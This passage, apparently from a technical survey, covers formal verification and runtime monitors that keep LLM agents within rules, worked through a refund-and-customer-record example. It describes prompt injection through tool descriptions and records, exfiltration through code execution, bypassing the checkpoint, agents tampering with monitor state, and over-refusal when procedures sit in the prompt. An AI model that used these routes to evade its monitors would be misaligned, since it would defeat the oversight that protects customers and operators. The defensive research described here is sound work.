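2. record  = read_record(customer 17)
3. receipt = issue_refund(customer 17, $40)
4. message = write_email(receipt)
5. send_email(customer 17's address, message)
```

Writing the plan before any tool retrieves data removes one route for attack. If a customer's record contains the sentence "send this file to the following address", that sentence can't add a step, because the model has finished planning by the time a tool retrieves the record. The sentence could still affect the text that a later model call writes, so the plan restricts where each piece of text can go.

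An attacker can also influence the planning. In Meijer's example, a tool description contains a hidden instruction to forward all mail "for compliance". The model reads the description while planning and may add that step to the plan. A user can also ask for such a step directly. The verification stage exists for both cases.

To check a rule about data, the verifier starts at a forbidden source and traces where later steps use its name. In the plan above, the source is *record*, and no later step uses it. The email depends only on *receipt*, so the plan passes if the refund tool's receipts contain nothing from the customer's record. If step 4 were write_email(record, receipt), the verifier would find a path from the record to an outside address and reject the plan before the agent had read anything. Meijer suggests using existing program-analysis tools such as CodeQL for this search. By contrast,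 a monitor that stops the email during the run acts only after the agent has retrieved and processed the private data.

This design also eases the problem of labeling text that the model writes after reading a record. In the plan, write_email is a separate model call that receives only the receipt, so the confirmation can go out without anyone judging whether its wording reveals the record.

For rules about results, Meijer suggests theorem provers such as Z3 and Dafny, which check that the steps' stated effects together produce the requested outcome. As the file-deletion example showed, this works only if those effects include frame conditions. The verifier also can't check values that are unknown until the run. If the plan looks up the recipient's address, for example, the system has to check during the run whether the address belongs to the company.

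Meijer presents a design and reports no experiments. He expects that planning in code will improve an agent's reasoning but says that nobody has formally measured the effect. Planning in advance also makes the agent less flexible. An agent can't plan its answer to a complaint it hasn't read, because the customer may want a refund, a new address or both. It could read the complaint first and then write a second plan, but the customer's text would then influence that plan. The verifier would still reject any forbidden flow of data, but it would not detect an unnecessary refund that the rules permit.

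### Conditions on each step

Meijer's checks treat the model's output as untrusted. *Lean4Agent* instead assumes the model does each step correctly and checks whether the workflow makes sense. It uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and its checks have three layers.

One kind of check works like the error checking in an ordinary compiler, finding unreachable nodes, invalid connections and steps that read a variable no earlier step has produced. Another gives each step a precondition, which must be true before the step runs, and a postcondition, which should be true afterward. For example, if the postcondition of "read the record" is a valid record with the fields *name* and *email*, but "issue the refund" requires an *order_number* that nothing in the workflow supplies, verification fails and identifies the missing condition. It catches this error even though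 both steps look reasonable in English.

The proof depends on an assumption that Lean4Agent calls LLMExec. If Π is the set of conditions that hold before step *i*, the assumption is

Π ⊨ *pre*ᵢ ⇒ there is a possible result Π′ of running step *i* with Π′ ⊨ *post*ᵢ

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". In words, when a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that satisfies its postconditions. Lean4Agent justifies this by observing that models usually perform short tasks well. Because the model can produce such a result but may not, a verified workflow can still fail in a particular run. The third layer therefore checks the recorded run against the postconditions and locates the step that broke one. It uses Lean where the condition is precise enough, ordinary programs for checks such as whether a web address works, and another language model for conditions stated only in English.

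Unlike the refund guard, Lean4Agent requires an assumption about what the model will do, because it checks whether the instructions are complete and consistent enough for a competent model to follow. A language model also writes the conditions from the English instructions, so the translation errors discussed earlier can occur here too.

The developers tested whether the second layer is useful by having a language model write several candidate workflows and comparing those that passed with those that failed. They used five leading models on two sets of tasks: 50 software repairs that would each typically take an engineer more than an hour, and 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed did better by 14.80% on the repairs and 9.07% on the questions. Another method, LeanEvolve, uses the diagnosis of a failed run to rewrite the workflow, which improved results on the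 repairs by an average of 7.47%.

These figures measure how often agents completed tasks, not how often they broke rules. They suggest that verification can identify better-written instructions, which also matters for the safe success rate, but not that a verified workflow is less likely to send out a customer record.

### Verifying a filter instead of a plan

VeriGuard (Miculicich et al., 2025) applies the proof to the program that checks the agent's actions, not to the agent's plan. Before deployment, a language model turns the safety requirements into a formal specification and writes a policy as code. VeriGuard tests the code and tries to prove that it meets the specification. If either step fails, the model revises the code. During the run, the verified code checks each proposed action before it takes effect. *Lean4Agent* describes the method as solver-backed verification of policies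 on individual actions.

For the refund cap, the specification might require that whenever the policy accepts a refund of *r*, *total* + *r* ≤ 500. Suppose the model's first policy accepts any refund with *r* ≤ 500. A solver looks for values that the policy accepts but the specification forbids, and finds *total* = 450 and *r* = 100. The model then changes the test to *total* + *r* ≤ 500, and the solver finds no such values.

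The company needs to verify this code only once, however many plans the agent makes. The proof depends on the specification being right and on the policy receiving the true value of *total*. But verifying the filter doesn't show in advance whether the agent can finish its task. An agent might verify a customer, read the record and promise a $100 refund before the filter blocks the payment. A check on the workflow or plan could have found that problem earlier.

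### Asking a solver what the permissions allow

Many agents have neither a fixed graph nor a complete plan, but their permissions still limit what they can do. Instead of checking whether a particular plan will break the rule, a solver can examine those permissions before the run to check whether any permitted action could break it.

OpenShell is an open-source sandbox, a restricted environment in which an agent runs. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outgoing requests against a policy. The supervisor can let the agent read from a service while blocking writes to it, and it keeps the real passwords and keys out of the agent's reach. A separate policy prover verifies what permissions the policy grants.

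Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, applies this kind of proof to permission changes during long runs. The basic question is one of containment. Suppose a company has approved an outer boundary *B*, and the agent needs a new policy *P*. The solver looks for a request *q* such that

*P*(*q*) ∧ ¬*B*(*q*)

The new policy stays within the boundary if there is no request that the policy permits but the boundary does not.

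Suppose the boundary lets the agent use the method GET, which reads data, on any web address beginning with `/customers/`. If the agent asks for GET access to `/customers/17/`, no request satisfies the formula, because the boundary already permits everything the new policy does. If the agent asks for `/customers/` without naming a method, the solver can return the request DELETE `/customers/17`. A reviewer might overlook the missing method in a long configuration file, but would immediately recognize that request as dangerous.

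The prover uses Z3, an SMT solver. An SMT solver handles numbers, text and other kinds of data as well as the true-or-false variables that a SAT solver works with. There are too many possible web addresses to test one by one, but the solver can reason at once about all addresses that start with a given string.

The prover also looks for dangers that arise from combinations of permissions, such as ways to take data out of the sandbox or get around a ban on writing. Suppose a policy allows only read requests to a code repository over the web, but also lets `git` connect to the same server without inspection. The agent could then use `git` to upload changes. The solver needs a description of what `git` can do to find this route, and if the description omits uploading, the solver may report that no route exists.

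The choice of policy language affects which questions a solver can always answer. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, explains that OpenShell is adopting Cedar partly because comparing two Cedar policies is decidable: a program can always determine whether one permits something the other does not. This comparison checks single requests, so it can't establish that a sequence of permitted requests is safe. Raman says the plans for OpenShell include further work on the prover and rules about time.

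### AWS Greenlight and sequences of calls

Greenlight, a service that AWS released in preview in December 2026, focuses mainly on sequences of actions. It blocks every tool and network destination that a team hasn't approved. According to Pogorelec, a language model drafts policies from materials the team selects, and automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Approved policies go to a gateway or sandbox outside the agent.

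Dickson notes in the CBINEWS report that enforcing rules outside an agent is not new, since AWS's earlier policy service and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit already do it. He writes that Greenlight, besides searching through possible orders of calls, supports rules that depend on what has already happened in the task and searches for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, also reports that Greenlight identifies combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. In the customer-service example, reading a record and emailing an outside address are both ordinary permissions, but an agent with both could leak the record.

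One standard way to search sequences is to describe a run of *k* calls as a single formula:

*Start*(*s*₀) ∧ *Next*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *Next*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ *Bad*(*s*ₖ)

The solver looks for a sequence of states that starts in a legal state, follows the next-state relation at each step and ends in a violation. Suppose refunds must total no more than $500, but the policy only limits each refund to $500. A single call can't break the total limit, but with two calls the solver can find a violation, such as refunds of $500 and $1. The resulting trace shows the company how its policy allows refunds to exceed the limit.

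If the solver finds nothing for two calls, a violation may still need three. Proving the rule for runs of any length takes another question, based on the induction used earlier. The solver looks for a *total* and a refund *r* > 0 such that

*total* ≤ 500 ∧ *total* + *r* ≤ 500 ∧ *total* + *r* > 500

These conditions describe a refund that passes the guard but breaks the rule. The last two conditions contradict each other, so no such refund exists. This completes the induction step.

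AWS says that Greenlight checks every possible order of calls, including ones nobody has thought of. That claim applies to the system as the solver represents it. Dickson praises AWS's documentation for including a page of limitations that lists the assumptions behind each kind of conclusion. Besides the accuracy of tools' reports and the exact spelling of values, several of the points he mentions could matter to the customer-service company:

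- **People's roles.** Greenlight doesn't know who is an administrator unless a rule or the tool call supplies that information. A rule that "only supervisors may approve refunds" needs a trustworthy source for the word "supervisor".
- **Rounding.** An agent might split a $500 refund into three equal payments. In exact arithmetic they add up to $500, but a payment tool that rounds each one to $166.67 sends the customer $500.01.
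- **The gateway.** A permission check applies to the particular runtime and gateway that the user names. It doesn't establish that the agent can't reach another gateway. If a second one also leads to the payment system, a correct proof about the first does not protect the company's money.
- **Questions without an answer.** Some checks end inconclusively, so the company can't treat the absence of a reported violation as a proof.

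The gateway assumption deserves the most attention, because if it is wrong, the other guarantees don't matter. Bellamkonda likewise says in the CBINEWS report that the protection depends on every relevant action passing through the checkpoint. A network engineer can test the assumption by trying to reach the payment system from the agent's environment without using the gateway.

Dickson advises companies to treat every result of the form "verified, assuming…" as a list of things they still have to check. He also recommends giving each rule a named owner and, until the rules have proved reliable, keeping a person involved in any irreversible action. This is sensible for a service in preview. AWS has named companies that plan to use Greenlight or are evaluating it, but Dickson notes that such commitments don't amount to a proven record in production.

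### Steps the agent invents during the run

All these checks depend on a description written before the run, which may only loosely cover what the agent does. Suppose the complaints workflow has a node called "resolve the complaint", in which a model can use every customer-service tool as often as it likes. The graph shows which tools belong to the node but not the order in which the model will call them. A cautious checker must allow for any order, so it will report that the workflow can break the identity rule. A checker that treats the node as a single harmless step would approve the workflow even if the agent reads the record before the identity check.

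The graph can also change during a run, because some frameworks let an agent add other agents or alter the connections between steps. Agentproof warns that a proof about the original graph may not hold after such a change unless the checker runs again. The same applies when a tool fails and the agent abandons its verified plan for another. The preview of AWS's Greenlight does not yet support several agents working together, though AWS plans to add this.

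Permission checks work better when an agent improvises. A proof that no permitted refund can raise the total above $500 covers every sequence of calls, including ones nobody predicted. But the proof is only as detailed as the policy's description of the tools. If the company's policy permits a tool called run_code without restriction, the agent can write a new program at step 40 that reads a record, encodes it and posts it to a website, and all of this counts as one permitted call.

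The company could remove run_code, but for many tasks people use an agent because it can write new programs. It could also restrict the files and network addresses that those programs can reach, so that any attempt to send data out must pass through the checkpoint as a separate request. The destination and contents are known at that point, so a monitor can compare them with what has already happened in the run.

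## Checking each action before it takes effect

A monitor has the trace so far and the actual values in one proposed tool call, but no information about what the model will do next.

### A monitor for the identity rule

The monitor can follow the identity rule, which requires verification before reading, with a small automaton for each customer:

| Current state | Identity tool returns "verified" | Agent asks to read the record |
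|---|---|---|
| *unverified* | go to *verified* | go to *violated* |
| *verified* | stay | stay |
| *violated* | stay | stay |

Every customer starts in *unverified*, and other events don't change the state. When a tool call arrives, the checkpoint computes which state the call would lead to. If that state is *violated*, the checkpoint blocks the call and leaves the automaton in its current state.

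| Event | Customer 17 | Customer 18 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity tool returns "verified" for 17 | *verified* | *unverified* | |
| Agent asks to read record 17 | *verified* | *unverified* | allow |
| Agent asks to read record 18 | *verified* | *unverified* | block |

The first two events form a good trace, and the third would turn it into a bad one. After the block, the agent can verify customer 18 and repeat the request. The automaton changes state when the identity tool returns its result, not when the agent requests the check. So if the agent sends the identity check and the read request together, the checkpoint must block the read or hold it until the result arrives.

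The monitor stores one state per customer, so it never has to reread the trace, and a check at step 1,000 takes about as long as one at step 10.

### Violated, settled or still open

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give a monitor three possible verdicts on an unfinished run:

- **False:** the run has already violated the rule, and no continuation can repair it.
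- **True:** the run can no longer violate the rule, whatever happens next.
- **Inconclusive:** some continuations satisfy the rule and others violate it.

The verdict on the identity rule for customer 17 is inconclusive at the start and becomes true once the agent verifies the customer, because every later read will come after that verification. The verdict for all customers stays inconclusive while any customer is unverified. If verification expires after an hour, as in the Dogwood version, even the verdict for customer 17 stays inconclusive, since the agent could read the record two hours after verification.

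Most safety rules for agents therefore remain inconclusive throughout a normal run. "Inconclusive" means that there is no answer yet, because the answer depends on what the agent does next, whereas "undecided" means that a checker failed to find it.

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) splits the inconclusive verdict for finite traces into two. A rule is temporarily true if it would hold if the run stopped now, and temporarily false if it would not. For example, "The agent answers every complaint" is temporarily false while a complaint is waiting, and the identity rule is temporarily true until the agent breaks it. The temporary verdict becomes final when the run ends.

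### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a single run and halt it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

The proof assumes that the monitor can't use future steps and that the run might stop at any moment. If the trace breaks the rule now, the monitor can't let it continue, even if a later step could repair it. The monitor also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. A rule that meets both requirements fits Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property.

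The monitor also has to evaluate each run on its own, so it cannot directly enforce the rule about customer records. An email reveals something from a record if the email would have been different had the record been different, and checking that requires comparing several possible runs. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the same result. Schneider's example is an automaton that forbids sending any message after reading a file. Applied to the customer-service agent, this rule would prevent leaks by email but also block harmless confirmations.

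Most checkpoints for agents refuse a bad call and tell the model why, so that it can try something else, rather than halting the whole run. Schneider also considered this option and found that adding it to a monitor that can already halt runs does not let the monitor enforce any more rules.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change the sequence of actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), call such a monitor an edit automaton. It can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions the program did not attempt. They require that the resulting sequence obey the rule, and that a run that already obeyed it keep its meaning.

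Suppose every refund needs an entry in an audit log, and the agent writes the entry after the refund, so the trace breaks the rule between the two steps. A monitor that can only halt the run would have to do so before the refund, because the run might end before the agent writes the entry. An edit automaton can hold the refund back, report to the agent that it went through, and release both actions once the agent writes the entry. If the agent never writes the entry, the refund is never issued. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

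Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for a class they call renewal properties, provided that a program can decide whether any finite trace obeys the rule and that a run with no actions obeys it. For an infinite run σ, a renewal property *P* satisfies

σ ∈ *P* ⇔ infinitely many finite openings of σ are in *P*

Whenever the sequence of actions so far obeys the rule, the monitor can release the actions it is holding. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, including the audit rule.

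"The agent answers every complaint" is not such a property if complaints overlap. Suppose a new complaint always arrives before the agent answers the previous one. The agent may answer all of them, yet at least one is always waiting. A monitor that held back actions until no complaint was waiting would hold them forever.

For many tool calls, the monitor also cannot pretend that the action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that needs a reply to its email before it can continue. A refund raises the same problem if the agent's next step uses the payment provider's receipt number, because the monitor has no real number to return.

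The checkpoint can add an action more easily when the action's content is fixed. It could write the audit entry itself, using the amount and customer number in the refund request, but it could not write a useful answer to a complaint.

### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

The monitor can never detect a violation of an "eventually" rule, because no finite delay breaks one. Schneider gives the example of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

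A requirement to answer every complaint becomes a safety property once it has a deadline, but whether a monitor can enforce it depends on how the deadline is measured. If the agent may make at most 20 tool calls between receiving a complaint and answering it, the monitor can block the twenty-first call. No run will then break the rule, although the customer may still have no answer. If the agent must answer within five days, the monitor can't prevent a violation, because time passes even while the agent is blocked. Schneider likewise says that a monitor can enforce a maximum waiting time measured in execution steps, but not one measured in seconds.

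A deadline in days is still useful because it gives the monitor a definite time to report a failure. It is more useful with an earlier alarm, such as a checkpoint that passes unanswered complaints to a person on day four, when there is still a day left to reply.

The company can also require the agent to meet the obligation before it takes a later action. "The agent sends a receipt before it issues another refund" is a safety property, and the checkpoint can enforce it by blocking the next refund. However, this rule doesn't ensure that the agent sends a receipt if it issues one refund and then stops.

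### AgentSpec: trigger, condition and response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, provide a small language for monitors of this kind. Each rule names an event, a condition to test when it occurs, and a response if the condition is true. The identity rule could look like this:

```
rule @unverified_read
trigger read_record
check !customer_is_verified
enforce stop
end
```

A rule can stop the agent, prompt the user, trigger a predefined action, or have the model examine its plan and propose another step. In one of the paper's examples, a bank transfer to anyone who is not a verified family member requires the user's confirmation.

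The condition `customer_is_verified` is a separate function, which might be written in Python and can examine the run so far. AgentSpec can therefore enforce rules about order, but the function's code specifies the order, not the rule itself. Anyone proving something about the rule must also analyze that code.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. The first was a coding agent that received 750 risky requests in 25 categories. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. In two categories, which account for 58 of the 422 cases, the agent's code did not contain the fault being tested. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them through as harmless, so about one flag in six would have interrupted a person unnecessarily.

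The second agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, at rates of up to 79%. With rules, it carried out none of them, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The third agent, a driving system, obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. The researchers knew the kinds of hazard when they wrote these rules, so the results don't show how well the rules would work against a new kind.

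The checks take very little time. Testing the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the coding agent's runs averaged 25.4 seconds. Waiting for a person or another model call would take much longer than the checks.

Some conditions can also easily fail to detect the actions they target. The paper suggests identifying file deletion by searching the program's text for a command such as `os.system("rm")`, but a program that deletes the same file another way would pass.

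### Agent-C: a solver that checks calls as the model writes them

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, put order into the rule language itself. In their system, Agent-C, the identity rule would be:

```
before(
  read_record(customer=c), True,
  f:check_id(customer=d),
  c == d && output(f) == "verified"
)
```

The last condition requires that the earlier check was for the same customer and returned "verified". Rules can also use the tools' own data. For example, one rule in the study allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card, so Agent-C looks up how the customer paid.

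Each tool call goes through four steps:

1. The model writes the tool's name and arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any data that the rules mention.
3. It adds the call to the trace and gives the solver Z3 the formula *trace* ∧ *rules*, with future events left as unknowns.
4. If the solver finds a continuation that satisfies the rules, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards it and has the model write another.

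When the formula has no solution, the verdict is "false" because no continuation could satisfy the rules, and Agent-C rejects the call. It also rejects the call if the solver reaches its two-minute limit without an answer, so a timeout may block a harmless action but never lets a violation through.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace satisfied the rules before the call, it still does afterward. Agent-C also has rules that require a later call, such as closing a file after opening it. It cannot force the model to make that call, so a run that stops too early ends in a separate error state that the guarantee does not cover.

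The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A run conforms if it breaks no rule. The paper calls the safe success rate "utility".

| Model and tasks | Conformance without → with Agent-C | Safe success without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
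| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

The evaluation also included 34 tasks in which a user tries to make the agent break the rules. On the 17 retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C completed the harmful task 29% of the time. With Agent-C, no model completed a harmful task. Over all 199 tasks, ordinary and adversarial, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

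The 100% result follows from the theorem, so it mainly confirms that the implementation works. The effect on task success is more informative, because the theorem doesn't predict it. Success rose because a rejected call often has a permitted alternative, such as verifying the customer first. But the gain can be small. On the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's conformance rate rose by 30 percentage points, while its success rate rose by only 1.5 points. Most of the runs that Agent-C kept within the rules still failed. Another study covered by Dantas and colleagues found that blocking can also leave task success very low.

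These models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules even without a monitor. The proof does not depend on the model, so it applies to newer ones too.

Kamath and colleagues also ran AgentSpec on the same tasks, using rules they wrote themselves. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec reached 84% conformance and 37% safe success on retail tasks. On airline tasks, its conformance was 79%, but its safe success of 38.7% was slightly higher than Agent-C's.

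Agent-C takes longer than a simple rule check. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a monitor and 409 with AgentSpec. Part of the extra time comes from rewriting rejected calls. If the developer runs an open model, Agent-C can return to the start of the call and choose different words. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal the word probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. On retail tasks with the smaller Qwen3-8B, prompting again kept conformance at 100% but lowered safe success from 42.1% to 36.5% and raised the output from 359 to 600 tokens per call to the agent.

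### Supervision by temporal contracts

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that avoids running a solver on each call. ContrAgent turns rules in finite-trace temporal logic into automata. It keeps amounts and counts outside the automaton, which receives only true-or-false facts such as "this refund is within the limit".

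Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. For refunds, the assumption might be that the policy service supplies a valid authorization, and the guarantee might be that the agent refunds no more than the authorized amount. If the service returns an invalid authorization, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption rather than a fault in the agent, which helps whoever investigates. The monitor still can't detect an authorization that looks valid but is wrong.

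Some contracts require one action to follow another. After a refund, for example, the agent may have to send the customer a confirmation. ContrAgent keeps the contract open and, at the end of the session, reminds the agent if the confirmation is missing. If the agent still doesn't send it, the contract fails.

The researchers tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which covers customer service in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. They ran 40 tasks in each field with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written procedure permitted some tasks and forbade others.

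| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted tasks, especially when the procedure was long. With ten or more constraints, the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks, compared with all of them under ContrAgent. ContrAgent added a median of 0.135 seconds to tasks that otherwise took 1.96 seconds. With a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 68% of permitted ones.

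Xiao and colleagues also replayed 5,435 recorded runs that had broken the procedures, and the contracts caught only 75% of them. Giving the monitor perfect information about whether the main action had succeeded raised this to 75.4%, so they attribute the remaining misses to rules that the contracts did not cover.

Another replay used attacks hidden in the text that tools return. For GPT-4o, the contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, with almost no loss of ordinary tasks. ContrAgent took its list of legitimate destinations from the benchmark's task descriptions, but a company would have to compile such a list itself. A replay also ends at the first block, so it can't show whether the agent would have found another harmful action.

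Tracking each contract separately is fast, but it can let the agent reach a point where it must break a rule. Suppose one rule requires a confirmation email after every refund, and another forbids all outside email once the agent has read a record. The agent reads the record and then asks to issue a refund. Each rule could still be satisfied on its own after the refund, so ContrAgent would allow it and later block the email. Its conflict check before the run would miss the problem because a run with no refund satisfies both rules. Agent-C combines all the rules into one formula. Its solver would find no valid continuation after the refund, so Agent-C would reject the refund and avoid the conflict.

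### Every action has to pass the checkpoint

These guarantees cover only the actions that reach the monitor. Schneider requires that the monitor receive a correct and complete account of what the program does, and that the program be unable to alter the monitor.

AgentSpec intercepts an agent built on the LangChain framework before an action, after its result, and at the end of the task. If the agent gets permission to start a script, and that script keeps running in the background and contacts the payment system directly, AgentSpec has no new LangChain action to intercept. ContrAgent also relies on the framework to report every event accurately. The payment system therefore has to refuse any request that doesn't come from the checkpoint.

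The monitor's memory needs similar protection. If the list of verified customers is in a file the agent can edit, the agent can add customer 18 and then read the record. The automaton will have applied its rules correctly, but to a false state. Showing that the checkpoint's code matches the automaton requires a separate proof.

### Checking and acting in one step

Simultaneous refunds can break the $500 cap even when every call passes the checkpoint. Suppose the company has already refunded a customer $300, and two requests for $150 arrive together.

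| Step | Refund A | Refund B | Ledger | Actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads $300; $450 is within the cap | | $300 | $300 |
| 2 | | reads $300; $450 is within the cap | $300 | $300 |
| 3 | pays $150 and writes $450 | | $450 | $450 |
| 4 | | pays $150 and writes $450 | $450 | $600 |

Both checks were correct when the checkpoint made them, but the customer has received $600. The ledger shows only $450, so a further refund of $50 would also pass.

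Agent-C's proof and the inductive proof of the cap both exclude this case by assumption. For Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process modifies the tools' data. Two agents, each with its own copy of Agent-C, could both obey their rules and still produce this result, as could one agent and an employee who issues a refund by hand.

One solution is to lock the customer's account from the check until the ledger update. Refund B then waits, reads $450, and fails because $450 + $150 = $600. Refunds to other customers can continue, but a slow payment provider keeps this customer's account locked.

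Alternatively, the checkpoint can reserve the money before it pays. In one indivisible database operation, it adds *r* to the reserved total only if *reserved* + *r* ≤ 500, where *reserved* includes everything already paid. Refund A raises the total to $450, so the checkpoint rejects refund B immediately. If A's payment fails, the checkpoint subtracts the $150 from the total. Blocked requests reserve nothing, so they don't use up the cap, whereas they do when a Dogwood policy counts requests.

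The condition to prove is now *paid* ≤ *reserved* ≤ 500. A new reservation can't push the total reserved above the cap, and a payment uses only money that the checkpoint has already reserved. When a payment request times out, the money may or may not have left the account. If the checkpoint cancels the reservation but the payment went through, *paid* can exceed *reserved*, and the cap is no longer guaranteed. The checkpoint therefore has to keep the $150 reserved until the payment provider confirms what happened.

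## Proving the checkpoint correct while assuming nothing about the model

A company can prove that *paid* ≤ *reserved* ≤ 500 without knowing anything about the language model, because the checkpoint is ordinary software and the model can affect the accounts only by sending it requests. But the proof must cover every request the model could send.

### The model as a source of arbitrary requests

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) builds such a proof in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against its stated conditions. The paper represents the language model as a method with a return type but no body. With no code to analyze, the verifier must allow for every value of that type, a treatment known as "havoc" semantics.

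Let *A* be the set of all requests that the tools' interface can express, and let *Next*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) mean that the checkpoint, on receiving request *a* in state *s*, can move the system to state *s*′. The theorem has the two premises of the earlier induction, with the second now stated for every request:

1. The invariant *I* holds in every starting state.
2. For every *s*, every *s*′ and every request *a* in *A*, *I*(*s*) ∧ *Next*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) → *I*(*s*′).

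By induction, *I* holds after any sequence of requests. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves a theorem of the same form, assuming that every action passes through the monitor and that the model can neither read nor change the monitor. The model's choices may be random or influenced by an attacker, but each run still produces one particular sequence of requests, and the theorem covers every such sequence.

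For the refund cap, a request can contain any customer and any number *r*. The checkpoint described earlier reserves *r* whenever *reserved* + *r* ≤ 500, and this guard makes the second premise false. Suppose the company has reserved and paid $450, and the model requests a refund of −$400. The guard accepts the request because $450 − $400 = $50, which is below the cap. Now *reserved* is $50 while *paid* is still $450, so the agent can obtain another $450 and the customer ends up with $900. Tests based on real conversations might never include a negative refund, but a proof has to cover every value of *r*.

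Adding the condition *r* > 0 fixes the guard. An accepted request can then only raise *reserved*, so the earlier argument for *paid* ≤ *reserved* ≤ 500 holds for every request.

### From the design to the running code

This argument concerns a short description of the checkpoint, and the real program is much longer. Moon and Varshney connect the two by refinement, which means showing that everything the code does corresponds to something the design allows. The proof needs a relation *R* between states of the design and states of the code, and three facts:

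- *R* relates the two starting states.
- Whenever *R* relates two states and the code takes a step on request *a*, the design can take a step on the same request that ends in a related state and has a matching outside effect.
- If the design's step obeys the policy, so does the matching step of the code.

Suppose the design keeps exact totals, but the code stores whole dollars and drops the cents. *R* requires the two totals to be equal. After a refund of $0.99, the design's total is $0.99 and the code's is $0, so the second condition fails and the verifier rejects the proof. Without that check, an agent could issue any number of $0.99 refunds.

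If all three facts hold and the design is safe for every sequence of requests, the code is safe too. Any run of the code has a matching run of the design with the same requests, and the third fact implies that the code's run is safe if the design's run is.

### Assuming that the model obeys

*Lean4Agent* makes nearly the opposite assumption, that the model can do each step correctly. This assumption requires only that *some* possible output of each step is satisfactory, whereas the theorem about arbitrary requests covers *every* output.

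A workflow might give the model the instruction "Work out what the customer is owed and refund that amount." If we assume the model can do this, a verifier can prove that the workflow can pay the customer correctly, provided the earlier steps supply the necessary information. If we assume nothing about the model, the verifier can prove only that the customer gets no more than $500. The customer may get nothing, because the model may never request a refund.

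Assuming that the model obeys therefore lets a developer reason about whether a task can succeed. But that assumption may be false in the runs that worry the company most, those in which the model misreads a policy or follows an attacker's instruction. Treating requests as arbitrary covers those runs, but it also means the checkpoint can't rely on a careful model's judgment. If a good reason for an exception isn't in the checkpoint's state, the checkpoint has to refuse.

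This approach also restricts which rules a company can prove will hold. Moon and Varshney limit their method to rules about requests, their arguments, outside effects and the system's state. This excludes rules about truthfulness and manipulation, because those depend on what the model's words mean. They add that the guarantee weakens as the interface widens. The run_code tool posed the same problem for permission checks.

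A company can use both kinds of proof, one to find instructions that could never work and the other to rule out forbidden effects.

### A verified agent framework

Moon and Varshney applied their method to PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines. Its main loop receives an action from the current step and moves to the next one. They gave it an interface with four kinds of action and proved three invariants: the agent reads only files under a chosen workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and takes no more than a set number of steps. The Dafny compiler then turned the verified code into Python.

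Language models wrote the specification and the proofs, and Dafny checked them. A model that can see the code might write a specification that just restates what the code does, so the model writing the safety rule received only the interface and a template. Three automatic checks then tested whether the specification was well formed, whether a proof stripped of its content still passed, and whether a proof with a deliberate error still passed.

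The researchers ran this process four times on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. When the researchers fed the compiled program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only the permitted ones. These results show that the proofs are practical for a very small framework. They don't show how useful an agent is when its actions must pass the checkpoint, or how much more work a framework such as LangChain would take, which Moon and Varshney leave for later.

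### Following data through files and programs

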